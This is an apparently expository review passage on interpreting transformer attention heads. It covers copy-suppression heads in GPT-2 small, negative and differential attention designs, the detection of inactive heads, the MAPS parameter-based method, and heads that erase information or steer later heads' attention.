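Wang and colleagues' hedging account predicts that negative heads make the model less confident. McDougall and colleagues tested this with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. They compared the entropy of the final prediction with and without each head's direct contribution. Most heads lower entropy, but L10H7 raises it, and its effect stands out more than any other head's. L11H10 and L8H10, another negative head, also have noticeable effects.

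Making a model less confident improves it only if it was too confident. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the tokens it gives a 70% chance come next about 70% of the time. The researchers used a measure of overconfidence that is 0 for perfect calibration and 1 for a model that is always certain. They report that L10H7 reduces overconfidence, again more noticeably than any other head, while most heads increase it.

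The paper also contains a contradiction on this point. It says that removing L10H7's direct effect turns GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident. Removing a head that reduces overconfidence should make the model more overconfident, so either this statement or the sign of the reported effect must be wrong. The entropy result doesn't depend on the calibration measure, and it is what one would expect from a head that lowers the model's top predictions.

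If L10H7 improves calibration, this may be a side effect, because any head that corrects excessive copying will tend to flatten predictions in which the copied word was the most likely.

### Why would training produce such a head?

McDougall and colleagues offer three theories, which they call speculative.

The first is the hedging account, in which negative heads form to reduce overconfidence.

The second theory is that negative heads correct crude copying. Most words are more likely to recur once they have appeared in a text, so early heads may learn to raise the probability of every word already in the text. A later head could then lower the probability of those that don't fit the current position, such as "love" after "love and".

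The third is that negative heads cancel the direct path's tendency to repeat the current token in models that use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding.

L10H7 mostly doesn't suppress function words such as "of" and "the", but this doesn't help us choose between the theories. Function words have short unembedding vectors, so the model may predict them less confidently, and the direct path repeats them less strongly. They are also so common that seeing one barely changes the probability that it will occur again, so there is less copying to correct.

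In their preprint, McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which have separate embedding and unembedding matrices. Using one matrix for both, as GPT-2 small does, therefore can't fully explain copy suppression, although it may explain why the strongest examples are in GPT-2 small and other models with shared matrices.

#### The order in which copying and suppression develop

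One way to examine the second theory is to check whether suppression develops alongside copying during training. Dahiya and Blondin provide evidence on this from Pythia. When the 160-million-parameter model most often repeated John wrongly, its copying heads were already active, but L8H9, the head that suppresses John most in the finished model, gave the second mention of John less than 1% of its attention. One thousand training steps later, L8H9 gave that mention 85% of its attention, and the model had begun to make the error less often.

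Dahiya and Blondin also transplanted all four of L8H9's weight matrices from the finished model into the early one. The logit difference rose from −0.753 to +0.849, about 35% of the way to its final value, so the early model already provided much of the information this head needs. The suppressing heads also became important late in the training of two GPT-2 models from Stanford researchers.

However, L8H9 lowers the logit of the name that the fully trained model should avoid, while L10H7 lowers the logit of the name the model is about to predict. The fact that copying develops before suppression is also compatible with the overconfidence theory, since a model can't be overconfident about a copied word before it has learned to copy. Dahiya and Blondin leave open whether suppression develops later because it is useful only once the model can copy, or because of the training data.

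#### A suppressing head that increases confidence

Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) found a case that doesn't fit the overconfidence theory in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*. They trained a model with one attention layer and two heads to sort lists of numbers. In some versions of the model, the heads developed similar QK circuits and opposite OV circuits, so both attended to the same numbers, but one raised those numbers' logits and the other lowered them.

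Replacing the suppressing head's output with its average left accuracy unchanged and slightly increased the loss. Entropy also rose, which means the head had been making the model more confident.

This can happen if the two heads' attention patterns differ slightly. Suppose the copying head adds 9 to the right number's logit and 1 to a rival's, while the suppressing head subtracts 0.4 from the right number's logit and 0.6 from the rival's. The gap grows from 8 to 8.2, although the suppressing head lowered both logits. With identical attention patterns and uniform OV entries, the suppressing head could only have narrowed the gap. Urdshals and Urdshals don't test this explanation. They suggest that suppressing heads adjust the copying head in whichever direction reduces the loss.

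In their experiments, the training data also affected whether a suppressing head formed. When they held the average gap between neighbouring numbers roughly constant, lists with very uniform gaps produced one working head and one that was almost switched off. Somewhat more varied gaps produced a copying head and a suppressing head, and with still more varied gaps, the two heads handled different numbers. In the case they followed through training, the weaker head first copied a shrinking range of numbers and then switched to suppressing all of them. They attribute the shrinking to weight decay, a training penalty on large weights.

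But the model lacks an essential part of copy suppression as McDougall and colleagues define it. Its heads work in parallel, so the suppressing head can't respond to the copying head's prediction. The experiment shows that training can produce opposite OV circuits without the sequence of steps found in GPT-2 small.

### Other models

McDougall and colleagues looked for similar heads in several model families, including Pythia models with more than six billion parameters. Among heads that both worked against repetition in random text and lowered the correct name's score in the sentences about Mary and John, the two effects were strongly correlated. This suggests that both effects often come from the same general rule. The comparison leaves out heads with only one of the effects, and the researchers found some of these when they measured copy suppression in ordinary text.

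In GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, two heads stood out most clearly in the QK test with unembedding vectors as queries. Both were among the three heads that most lowered the correct name's logit. But *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes a negative head in the same model, L19H1, that attends to the subject and lowers its logit, which helps the model answer correctly. A negative OV circuit can therefore help or hurt on the same task, depending on which name the QK circuit selects. The heads that influence L19H1's queries are mostly different from those that influence the model's name movers.

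The researchers found copy suppression heads in both Llama-2 models they examined, L26H28 in the 7-billion-parameter model and L30H24 in the 13-billion-parameter one. These heads had much smaller direct effects than L10H7, perhaps because larger models spread copy suppression over more heads. In the sentences about Mary and John, the Llama-2 heads didn't separate into one group that made the correct name more likely and another that made it less likely, so these models may solve the task differently.

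## What an attention pattern shows without the output

Someone who plotted only L10H7's attention on the sentences about Mary and John would see it attend to the indirect object, and would probably take it for a name mover. Plots of other texts might reveal that it attends to tokens by a different rule, but no attention plot would show that it lowers those tokens' logits. This limit on attention plots applies to every head with ordinary softmax attention, because of how a head combines its weights with its output.

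### From non-negative weights to an unknown effect

The softmax gives a head non-negative weights that sum to one, so the head's mixture of values is a convex combination, a weighted average that lies between them. Lu (2025), in *ZeroS Linear Attention*, points out that such weights allow only additive blending.

No such limit applies to $W_{OV}$. Training can turn it into any matrix whose rank doesn't exceed the head's width, including one that copies its input, reverses it or shrinks it almost to nothing. Because the head is narrower than its input, $W_{OV}$ maps some source vectors to zero. Ignoring bias terms, such a vector contributes nothing to the output even if it receives all the attention.

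In the decomposition that Ferrando and colleagues use, each source contributes its attention weight times whatever $W_{OV}$ makes of its vector. Suppose we keep the pattern and multiply $W_{OV}$ by a number $c$:

$$A_{ij}\,(c\,W_{OV})\,x_j = c\,\left(A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j\right)$$

Setting $c$ to −1 reverses the sign of every contribution, and setting it to 0.01 shrinks every contribution to a hundredth of its size. Substituting an unrelated matrix would make the head write something else. The head's own attention pattern on the text stays the same in all these cases, because the model computes it before adding the head's output to the residual stream. The pattern therefore doesn't determine the sign, size or content of the head's effect.

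This argument is about what is possible. Patterns would still be a reliable guide in practice if training paired each kind of pattern with one kind of output, but it doesn't always do so. For example, the negative name movers attend to the indirect object because of what the name movers write, as McDougall and colleagues showed, and then lower its logit.

The same problem arises when researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its attention as a whole. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why a model told not to use a certain word sometimes uses it anyway. At the point where the model either produces the word or avoids it, the forbidden word in the instruction received more attention than "Do not", both when the model failed and when it succeeded. In cases with intermediate pressure towards the word, the successful runs attended slightly more to it in layers 20 to 24 than the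 failed runs did. These figures don't support the explanation that the model fails because it attends to the wrong words, though they are averages over heads and could hide a few heads whose attention did differ.

### Attention with negative weights

Since part of the argument rests on the softmax, it is worth asking what changes in a model whose attention weights can be negative. *Integral Transformer* (2025) describes two such designs. One is Cog Attention, which Lv and colleagues proposed in 2024. It applies the softmax to the absolute values of the scores and then restores their signs:

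$$A_{ij} = \text{sign}(s_{ij}) \times \text{softmax}\left(|s_{ij}|\right)$$

A destination with three sources that score 3, 1 and −3 shows the difference:

| Score | Ordinary softmax | Signed softmax |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| −3 | 0.002 | −0.47 |

An ordinary head gives almost no weight to a source that scores −3, whereas a signed head subtracts that source's value as strongly as it adds the value of a source that scores 3.

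The other design appears in *Differential Transformer* (2024). Each head computes two attention patterns from separate queries and keys, and subtracts one from the other before applying the result to a single set of values:

$$A = \text{softmax}(S_1) - \lambda\,\text{softmax}(S_2)$$

Here $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the two tables of scores. The model learns $\lambda$ as an offset from a constant that rises from 0.2 in the first layer towards 0.8 in the deepest layers. If the first pattern gives three sources weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the second gives them 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the final weights are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.2, which sum to $1 - \lambda$ instead of 1.

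The design is meant to cancel noise, meaning attention to irrelevant parts of the text, much as noise-cancelling headphones subtract background sound. In a test that required retrieving a fact from the end of a long context, it raised attention to the answer from 0.09 in an ordinary transformer to 0.40 and lowered attention to the irrelevant context from 0.49 to 0.01.

Multiplying out the formula shows that the head is equivalent to two ordinary heads that read the same values, where the second has the first one's OV matrix multiplied by $-\lambda$. A normalisation step then rescales their combined output. A copying head and a suppressing head form the same arrangement, except that an ordinary transformer has to learn the two opposite OV matrices separately.

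The original model's weights weren't public, so Kong, Jang and Kwak trained their own model of this type for *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (2025). It gave negative attention weights to a substantial fraction of the tokens in the context. Above the lowest layers, it also had fewer attention weights near zero than an ordinary transformer, so the subtraction does more than remove irrelevant tokens. In a sentence of the Mary and John type, it gave the irrelevant subject a negative weight, while softmax attention gave it a high positive one. Kong and colleagues argue that if the QK circuit can mark a source as something to subtract, the OV circuit doesn't have to filter it out.

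#### What moving the sign changes

For a single contribution, it makes no difference which factor carries the minus sign:

$$(-A_{ij})\,W_{OV}\,x_j = A_{ij}\,(-W_{OV})\,x_j$$

A signed attention pattern therefore still doesn't determine the sign of the head's effect. A head that gives "love" a weight of −0.5 lowers the logit of "love" if the OV circuit copies, and raises it if the OV circuit suppresses. Reading every negative weight as suppression would repeat the mistake of inferring a head's effect from its pattern alone.

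Across many inputs, though, the two placements aren't equivalent. The QK circuit has access to the destination as well as the source, so with signed weights a single head could handle "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" without the side effects that trouble an ordinary head. Suppose the OV entries from "keep" are 3 for "mind" and −3 for "bay":

| Destination | Weight on "keep" | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
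|---|---|---|---|
| "in" | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| "at" | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

Lu claims that a single layer of ordinary attention can't express subtraction. That is true of one head with a fixed set of values, but not of a layer with several heads, because two heads with opposite OV matrices can add one source and subtract another.

Kong and colleagues also moved the subtraction in the other direction. They had noticed that the absolute values of the differential weights often resembled ordinary softmax weights, which suggested that an existing model's patterns could stay as they were. So they left the softmax in place and subtracted a learned projection of the head's mixture from the mixture itself:

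$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda\,W_D\,r_i = (I - \lambda W_D)\,r_i$$

One can merge this linear map into $W_O$, which leaves an ordinary head with a different OV matrix. Any benefit must therefore come from how the model trains, since ordinary heads can compute the same function. After further training with this change, the average score of a Llama model with three billion parameters rose from 60.2 to 64.2 over 11 benchmarks, while the best of the other training methods reached 61.9 on the same data. About nine tenths of the gain came from two benchmarks, so it is weaker evidence for a general improvement than the average suggests.

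### Attention sinks and inactive heads

A head's attention weights must sum to one, so the head has to attend somewhere even when no token in the text is useful. Many heads put most of their attention on an attention sink, a token that carries little meaning and is often the first in the text. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, sorted heads by where they attend most selectively. In Pythia 410M and several models with about a billion parameters, at least 70% of heads were classed as attending to the first token.

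If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head writes almost nothing, however much attention the sink receives. Some researchers therefore treat heavy attention to the first token as a sign that a head is inactive. This inference depends on the size of the value vector, which the attention pattern doesn't show. It also misses inactive heads that spread their attention over several tokens with small values, or over tokens with larger values that happen to cancel.

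Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested how well such inferences work. They compared 12 ways of scoring a head. Some used only attention weights, such as the average weight on the first token. Others used the length of the value vectors or of the head's output, either directly or relative to the layer's average. For each question in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, they zeroed the output of every head whose score passed a threshold. They then measured how many heads they could remove with each score while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original.

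| Share of heads removed | By first-token attention | By the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.56% | 17.11% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.46% | 19.54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.25% | 7.54% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.04% | 9.88% |
| Average of 14 models | 4.61% | 12.18% |

The last column has an unfair advantage because it compares the best of 11 scores for each model with a single score. But one of those 11, the average length of the head's output relative to its layer, was the best of all 12 scores in eight of the 14 models and among the top three in 13. First-token attention was the best in three.

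The two methods also pick out different heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set each score's threshold to flag about 10% of heads. Except for the layer-relative version of first-token attention, every other score shared less than a fifth of its flagged heads with first-token attention.

The thresholds partly explain why first-token attention did so badly on the OLMo models. To flag 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on MMLU questions, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to lower the threshold to an average weight of 7.7%, and a head that gives the first token 8% of its attention is hardly concentrating on it. On PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, flagging the same share of heads required a threshold of 26.5%. The flagged heads were mostly in late layers on MMLU, but many were in early layers on PIQA. For relative output length, the threshold and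 the layers of the flagged heads barely changed between datasets.

These experiments support measuring the output, but they have some limits. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions can stay the same while a model gets worse at other things. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also cite work by Guo and colleagues on Llama-2-7B, in which how much zeroing a head hurt the model could depend on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub, so "inactive" describes a head's behavior on a given input, not a permanent property of the head. They also use "output" to mean the mixture $r_i$ before $W_O$ is applied. A short mixture usually makes a small contribution to the stream, but $W_O$ can stretch some directions more than others.

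### Weighting attention by the value

There is a simple way to correct a pattern for size. Instead of the weight alone, one plots the length of the vector that each source contributes:

$$A_{ij}\,\lVert W_{OV}\,x_j \rVert$$

Kobayashi and colleagues introduced the method of weighting attention by the size of the values in their 2020 paper *Attention Is Not Only a Weight*. Lieberum and colleagues also weighted attention this way in a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a large language model.

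Suppose a head gives the first token 90% of its attention and "love" the remaining 10%. If $W_{OV}$ turns the first token into a vector of length 0.1 and "love" into one of length 5, their contributions to the head's output have lengths of 0.09 and 0.5. "Love" then accounts for about 85% of the total length, despite receiving only 10% of the attention. A head can therefore attend mostly to an attention sink while other tokens contribute most of its output.

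Some versions of the weighted pattern use the length of the value, $\lVert W_V x_j \rVert$, which is easier to get from a running model but ignores the effect of $W_O$. All versions discard direction, so two heads with the same attention pattern have identical weighted patterns even if one's $W_{OV}$ is the negation of the other's. Two long contributions can also cancel each other, in which case the plot shows two strong sources although the head writes nothing. A long vector may also point far from the unembedding vector of any plausible next word.

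Replacing the length of $W_{OV}\,x_j$ with the dot product $u_w \cdot W_{OV}\,x_j$ recovers the sign of each source token's effect on the logit of token $w$. The result is the head's direct contribution to that logit, split by source token. The plot still looks like an attention pattern, but the information that the pattern lacked comes from the OV circuit.

### Different patterns with the same output

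So far the pattern has stayed fixed while the output varied. The reverse is possible too. Take a head of width 64 that reads from $n$ sources, and change each weight by a small amount $\delta_j$. The new weights still sum to one, and the output stays exactly the same, if

$$\sum_j \delta_j = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j \delta_j\,v_j = 0$$

The first condition is one equation, and the second is 64, one for each entry of the value vectors. With 66 or more sources, there are more unknowns than equations, so some non-zero set of changes satisfies every equation. Softmax weights are always greater than zero, so scaling the changes down far enough keeps every weight positive. On any text longer than a short paragraph, infinitely many patterns therefore give the same head output.

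The derivation doesn't show how different those patterns can be. In *Attention Is Not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied this in text classifiers built mostly on recurrent networks rather than transformers. They found very different attention weights that led to almost the same prediction, and concluded that one shouldn't present a model's weights as the reason for its answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected in *Attention Is Not Not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each input. A trained model computes its weights with one rule for every input, and the alternatives might not follow from any rule the model could have learned.

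In a transformer, that rule is the QK circuit, and the objection is fair. Query and key matrices that also work on other texts may be unable to produce the attention weights that solve the equations above for one text. The objection limits what one can conclude about why the model attends as it does, but it doesn't justify inferring a head's effect from its attention pattern. Both sides were asking which words a prediction depends on, and a head's output can depend heavily on a word while making that word less likely.

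### What patterns do establish

A pattern can rule things out. If a head gives a source a weight of zero, that source contributes nothing through that head at that destination, whatever the OV matrix does. For small weights there is an upper limit. If $\sigma$ is the largest factor by which $W_{OV}$ can stretch any vector, then

$$\lVert A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j \rVert \le A_{ij}\,\sigma\,\lVert x_j \rVert$$

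An attention pattern shows which positions can directly affect a head's output, and this often rules out most of the text. But a word whose own position receives no attention can still affect the output through another position that does. For example, when an induction head reads from the position of "sat", that position also carries information about "cat".

An attention pattern can also suggest what a head outputs, because training may produce some combinations of pattern and output much more often than others. For example, a head that attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token is well placed to copy that token, and most such heads probably do.

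Xu's work gives some evidence for this. Part of the method is a screen that uses attention alone. It divides a head's weight on the position of interest by the weight it would have if attention were uniform. For induction, the test sequences consist of random tokens in which a pair A B occurs, followed later by a second A, and the position of interest is that of B. In a sequence of 256 tokens, the threshold of 50 corresponds to about 20% of the head's attention. (Xu also reports scores in the millions for some previous-token heads. The formula can't produce those at this length, so the baseline must have been different there.)

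Xu then set the outputs of the selected heads to zero and compared the effect with that of zeroing randomly chosen heads in the same layers. In every model tested, three to six heads were necessary for induction. In Pythia 410M, removing all heads above the threshold reduced accuracy to zero. The result is less impressive in the larger models, which did badly even with all their heads intact. Pythia 1B predicted the right token in about 4% of the sequences and OLMo 1B in 1%.

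Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model on simple stories that sometimes contained a secret codeword, which the model later had to recall. Four heads in the first layer attended back to the codeword. Removing them reduced accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while removing four other heads from the same layer made no difference. In five further training runs, the model learned the same task with different heads.

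Even so, Xu calls each step of the method unsound on its own and requires an ablation before any causal claim. A companion paper reports that different model families perform the same task with different main attention patterns, so a screen that works for one family may select for the wrong pattern in another. Removing heads as a group also doesn't show whether each head helps or hurts. If two strong copying heads and a weaker suppressing head pass the same screen, removing all three still lowers accuracy.

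#### Attention roles in 1,088 heads

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison on another copying task, using five Pythia models with 1,088 heads in total. The model sees five random words and a target, then ten other words, then the first five again, and has to produce the target. The researchers repeatedly searched for the connections between components that the task requires, using words of different frequency. They also assigned roles to heads based on attention statistics, such as how much a head attends to the previous token or to the start of the text.

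The connections found at every frequency form a shared core, and the attention roles predicted well which heads belonged to it. In all five models, the odds of being in the core were 3.7 to 14.4 times as high for previous-token heads as for others. In Pythia-1.4b, all 25 heads that attended from the final position to the target were in the core. Heads that attend mainly to the start of the text were much rarer in the core than outside it.

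The weights gave further support. One can use them to measure how strongly one head's output can feed into another head's keys. By this measure, previous-token heads had stronger connections to the keys of heads that attended to the target than to those of other heads in the same layers.

However, all this evidence concerns whether the heads matter and how they find their source, and doesn't establish that they copy it. The connection to a previous-token head runs through the keys, so it belongs to the QK circuit. Membership of the core also doesn't show whether a head promotes or suppresses the target. The search keeps a connection if cutting it changes the model's predictions enough, so a head that strongly suppresses the target would pass as easily as one that copies it.

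Knowing that a head is a sink head also does not reliably show how large its effect is. Some connections appeared at only one word frequency, and sink heads, which attend to the start of the text, were overrepresented among them. Adding these connections to the core raised accuracy considerably, and by nearly as much for words of other frequencies.

Testing whether a head's attention role agrees with its OV circuit requires scoring the two separately. Researchers who have done this for induction have mostly found agreement, as in the two-layer model studied by Elhage and colleagues. But the largest models studied by Olsson and colleagues contain anti-induction heads, which would count as induction heads if scored on attention alone.

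## What the output-value circuit shows without the attention

An induction head and an anti-induction head can attend to the same tokens, but we can tell them apart by their OV weights without running the model on any text. Perhaps we can read a head's whole role from these weights and ignore its attention. Unlike its attention pattern, a head's weights are the same for every text. A head that copies names in one set of prompts may do something else in prompts nobody has tried. Running the model over its entire training corpus would catch more of these cases, but this takes a lot of compute and is impossible without the corpus.

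*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, by Elhelo and Geva, turns this idea into a method called MAPS (Mapping Attention head ParameterS) and applies it to six models, from GPT-2 xl to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

### How MAPS scores a head

MAPS starts from a head's OV table. In five of the six models, Elhelo and Geva first passed the token embeddings through the first MLP, much as McDougall's group did for L10H7. They got better results without this step in the largest Llama model.

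They then define an operation as a list of token pairs. The list for "country to capital", for example, includes Bulgaria with Sofia and Chile with Santiago. If $R$ is the operation, $D_R$ its list of pairs and $m_s$ the table's column for source token $s$, the head's relation score is

$$\phi_R = \frac{1}{|D_R|} \sum_{(s,t) \in D_R} \mathbb{1}\left[\, t \in \text{top}_k(m_s) \,\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the target $t$ has one of the $k$ highest entries in the column and 0 otherwise. A head that puts the right capital among the top $k$ for 20 of 40 countries scores 0.5. Copying is the special case where each token is paired with itself. To measure suppression, Elhelo and Geva reverse the sign of the table, as Wang's group did for names.

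They set $k$ to 1 for copying and 10 for most other operations in GPT-2 xl, Phi-2 and the Pythia models. They used 3 and 25 for the Llama models, whose vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens contains more variants of each word. The 20 operations also include finding a word's first letter, forming comparatives and translating from English into Spanish.

A head counts as implementing an operation if it scores at least 15%. To check that this threshold isn't too low, Elhelo and Geva scored random matrices whose entries had the same mean and spread as the trained ones. No random matrix passed in five of the models. In GPT-2 xl, 5 random matrices passed, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads. A score of 15% is therefore unlikely to arise by chance, but a head can pass while failing on 85% of the pairs.

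Between 20% and 36% of the heads that passed the test for some operation also suppressed at least one. In GPT-2 xl, 71 heads copy names by this test and 23 suppress them.

### Do the scores match what heads do?

Elhelo and Geva compared the scores with real outputs on prompts such as "This is a document about England". They recorded what each head wrote at the last word and applied the same top-$k$ test to it. They did this once with the head's attention fixed on the last word and once with its attention left free. For each operation, they then correlated the scores from the weights with the scores from the outputs, across all heads in the model. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1 8B:

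| Operation | Attention fixed | Attention free |
|---|---|---|
| Name copying | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| First letter of a word | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Work to location | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Last letter of a word | 0.67 | 0.36 |

The correlations often fell further in other models when attention was free. For name copying, the correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.70 in GPT-2 xl and from 0.86 to 0.57 in Pythia 12B.

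With the attention fixed, the experiment shows that a token's embedding is a fair substitute for the head's input deeper in the model. It can't show when the head would attend to that token. The free condition is only a weak test of this, because the prompts are short and the word of interest is always last. Only three of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1 8B pass the threshold for name copying, so the correlation of 0.95 may depend heavily on a few high scores.

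Removing heads gives stronger evidence. When Elhelo and Geva asked Pythia 12B for the capitals of countries, it was right 97% of the time. They then set the outputs of the 75 heads with the highest country-to-capital scores to zero at the last position, and accuracy fell to 0%. Removing randomly chosen heads instead left accuracy at 95%. Removing the 75 high-scoring heads hardly changed accuracy on two unrelated tasks. Only 31 heads in this model pass the 15% threshold for capitals, so the 75 must include many with weak scores.

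In Llama-3.1 8B, removing 19 heads reduced accuracy on capitals from 89% to 22%. But removing the 54 heads with the highest scores for translation into Spanish raised accuracy on that task from 94% to 97%. Other heads or MLPs can evidently translate into Spanish, at least when those heads are missing.

### Describing heads without a list of operations

A list of 20 operations can't cover everything heads do, so MAPS also has an open-ended version. It finds the 30 tokens whose embeddings $W_{OV}$ stretches most relative to their length, and lists the five highest-scoring outputs for each. Elhelo and Geva gave these lists to GPT-4o, a language model, and asked it to describe any pattern. In Pythia 6.9B, for example, head L16H11 maps "weeks" to "months", "months" to "year" and "years" to "decade".

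GPT-4o described a pattern in 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. Five graduate students then checked 272 of these heads and agreed with GPT-4o in 80% of cases about whether there was a pattern. In 87% of the disagreements, GPT-4o had described a pattern that the students couldn't see. If the sample is representative, correcting for these errors lowers the share of heads with a visible pattern from 62% to about 47%.

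This version also covers only the highest outputs. A head like L10H7 mainly affects the lowest ones, so GPT-4o might find no pattern in the head's list, or describe a side effect.

Elhelo and Geva list several limitations of MAPS. It leaves out the QK matrix and the bias terms. It can describe only operations that pair one token with another, so it misses idioms and anything that depends on position. It also covers early layers poorly, perhaps because heads there produce information for later layers instead of predictions about the next word.

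### What a head would write if it attended

The most basic objection is that every column of an OV table is conditional. Elhage and colleagues define the entries as the effect a source token has if the head attends to it. Replacing the head's QK matrix with any other would not change the table.

In GPT-2 small, how much the head L8H11 copies names depends on the prompt. MAPS finds 21 name-copying heads in that model besides the three name movers, and only six of them are backup heads that Wang's group had identified. L8H11 is one of the other 15, and MAPS gives it a score of 0.88 for copying names. When the prompt was "This is a document about" followed by a name, the score calculated from the head's actual output was only 0.23. That score rose to 0.92 when the prompt instead listed names, each followed by an arrow and the same name again.

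The weights are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the head's input. Elhelo and Geva attribute it to how much attention the name receives. When they forced the unlisted heads to attend to the name, the scores from the weights and the scores from the outputs correlated at 0.94. The table correctly predicted what these heads write when they attend to a name, but not whether they would attend to it.

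Even a perfect copying head can therefore help or harm a prediction. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of any name it reads and nothing to the logit of any other name. In the sentence about Mary and John, its contribution to the gap between the two logits is

$$3 \times (A_{\text{Mary}} - A_{\text{John}})$$

If the head gives Mary 60% of its attention and John 10%, it widens the gap by 1.5 in Mary's favour. If it gives John 60% and Mary 10%, it moves the gap by 1.5 towards John, the wrong answer. The copying heads in Dahiya and Blondin's half-trained Pythia models also tended to move the gap towards the wrong answer.

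### Clearing old information or suppressing a word

Negative OV weights are ambiguous for the same reason. Let $P$ be a projection, a matrix that keeps the part of a vector lying along certain directions and removes the rest, and suppose a head has $W_{OV} = -P$. Its non-zero eigenvalues are all −1. Ignoring normalisation, the stream at destination $i$ after the head has written is one of the following:

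$$x_i - P x_i \quad \text{(attending only to } i\text{)} \qquad\qquad x_i - P x_j \quad \text{(attending only to } j\text{)}$$

When the head attends to its own position, it erases what that position held along the directions $P$ keeps. When it attends to another position $j$, it leaves that information in place and adds the negative of what position $j$ holds along those directions. If position $j$ holds "love" and $P$ keeps the direction of its unembedding vector, the head lowers the logit of "love", as L10H7 does when the model is about to repeat the word. The same OV matrix can therefore clear old information in one head and suppress copying in another.

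A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and whatever a component adds to the stream stays there unless another component removes it. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some heads therefore clear space in the stream by removing what other components added.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, measured such clearing in GELU-4L, a model with four layers and eight heads per layer. They followed the output of L0H2 through the stream using a projection ratio,

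$$PR(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

where $b$ is the output of L0H2 and $a$ is the stream at some later point. A ratio of 1 means the output is fully present along its own direction, and 0 means it is gone. The ratio stayed near 1 until the attention heads of layer 2 wrote to the stream, and then fell to 0.12. Six of these heads wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2, together cancelling about 91% of its output in the median case.

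To test whether the six heads were responding to L0H2, Janiak and colleagues removed L0H2's output from the heads' value input and left the rest of their input unchanged. This raised the ratio after layer 2 from 0.12 to 0.91. Most of the erasure therefore depends on the heads reading what L0H2 wrote and writing its negative.

This also affects how to read the OV table of the head whose output is erased, because multiplying by the unembedding matrix treats everything a head writes as if it reached the logits. In the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", L0H2 appeared under direct logit attribution to raise the logit for "bottom" relative to "top". But when Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its apparent contribution stayed the same, while the contributions of other heads changed sharply, so L0H2 wasn't using the sentence to choose "bottom".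 Across ordinary text, the six erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent effect on the gap between the top two predictions. These results come from one small model and one erased head, so they don't show how common such erasure is.

A head can also clear and suppress at the same time. In a model with tied embeddings, a late head that removes the current token's embedding also makes the model less likely to repeat that token immediately. McDougall and colleagues describe this effect in their third theory of why negative heads form.

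Negative outputs can also seem to enforce a rule, as they do for one head in the digit-placing model of *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*. When the head reads a digit in one column of the puzzle, it lowers the logit of that digit for every cell in the column and slightly raises it in the neighbouring columns. The diagonal of the head's OV table would show only a small part of this, because the head affects many tokens besides the one it reads.

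### Heads that change where later heads attend

Some heads matter mainly because of their effect on other heads. In the sentences about Mary and John, the name movers have to attend to "Mary" and not to "John". To find which earlier heads cause this, Wang and colleagues used path patching again, this time replacing each head's output only where it enters the name movers' queries. The heads that mattered were L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10. Replacing the outputs of all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", so Wang and colleagues called them S-inhibition heads, with S for the subject.

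An S-inhibition head writes a vector $h$ at the last word of the sentence. A name mover in a later layer builds its query from a stream that includes $h$, so its score for each source $j$ changes by

$$\Delta s_j = h^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$$

where $W_{QK}$ belongs to the name mover. The unembedding matrix doesn't appear in this expression, so $h$ can have a large effect on the prediction without pointing towards any word.

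Suppose a name mover would give Mary and John 50% of its attention each, but the S-inhibition head $h$ lowers John's attention score by 2. The weights become 88% and 12%. If the name mover adds 3 times each name's attention weight to that name's logit, the gap between the two logits grows from 0 to about 2.3. $h$ causes all of this change, although its direct contribution to both logits may be zero.

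#### A position instead of a word

The S-inhibition heads give an average of 51% of their attention to the second "John". From there they pass on two signals, one identifying the name and the other the position where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated the two using sentences in which one signal was reversed, and found that the position signal had the greater effect.

The S-inhibition heads barely need to attend to the first "John" to pass on its position, because earlier heads have already written that position at the second "John". When Wang and colleagues altered only the position signal in the output of these earlier heads, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing the names but keeping their positions had less than 8% of that effect.

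An OV table misses the S-inhibition heads' signal in both its inputs and its outputs. Its column for "John" is based on the word alone, so it leaves out what earlier heads have added at that position. Its rows are the logits of words, so no row represents "avoid the fourth token". The S-inhibition heads therefore score 0% on a copying test that L9H9 passes every time. This score shows only that the S-inhibition heads aren't name movers.

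#### Tracing the signal in the weights

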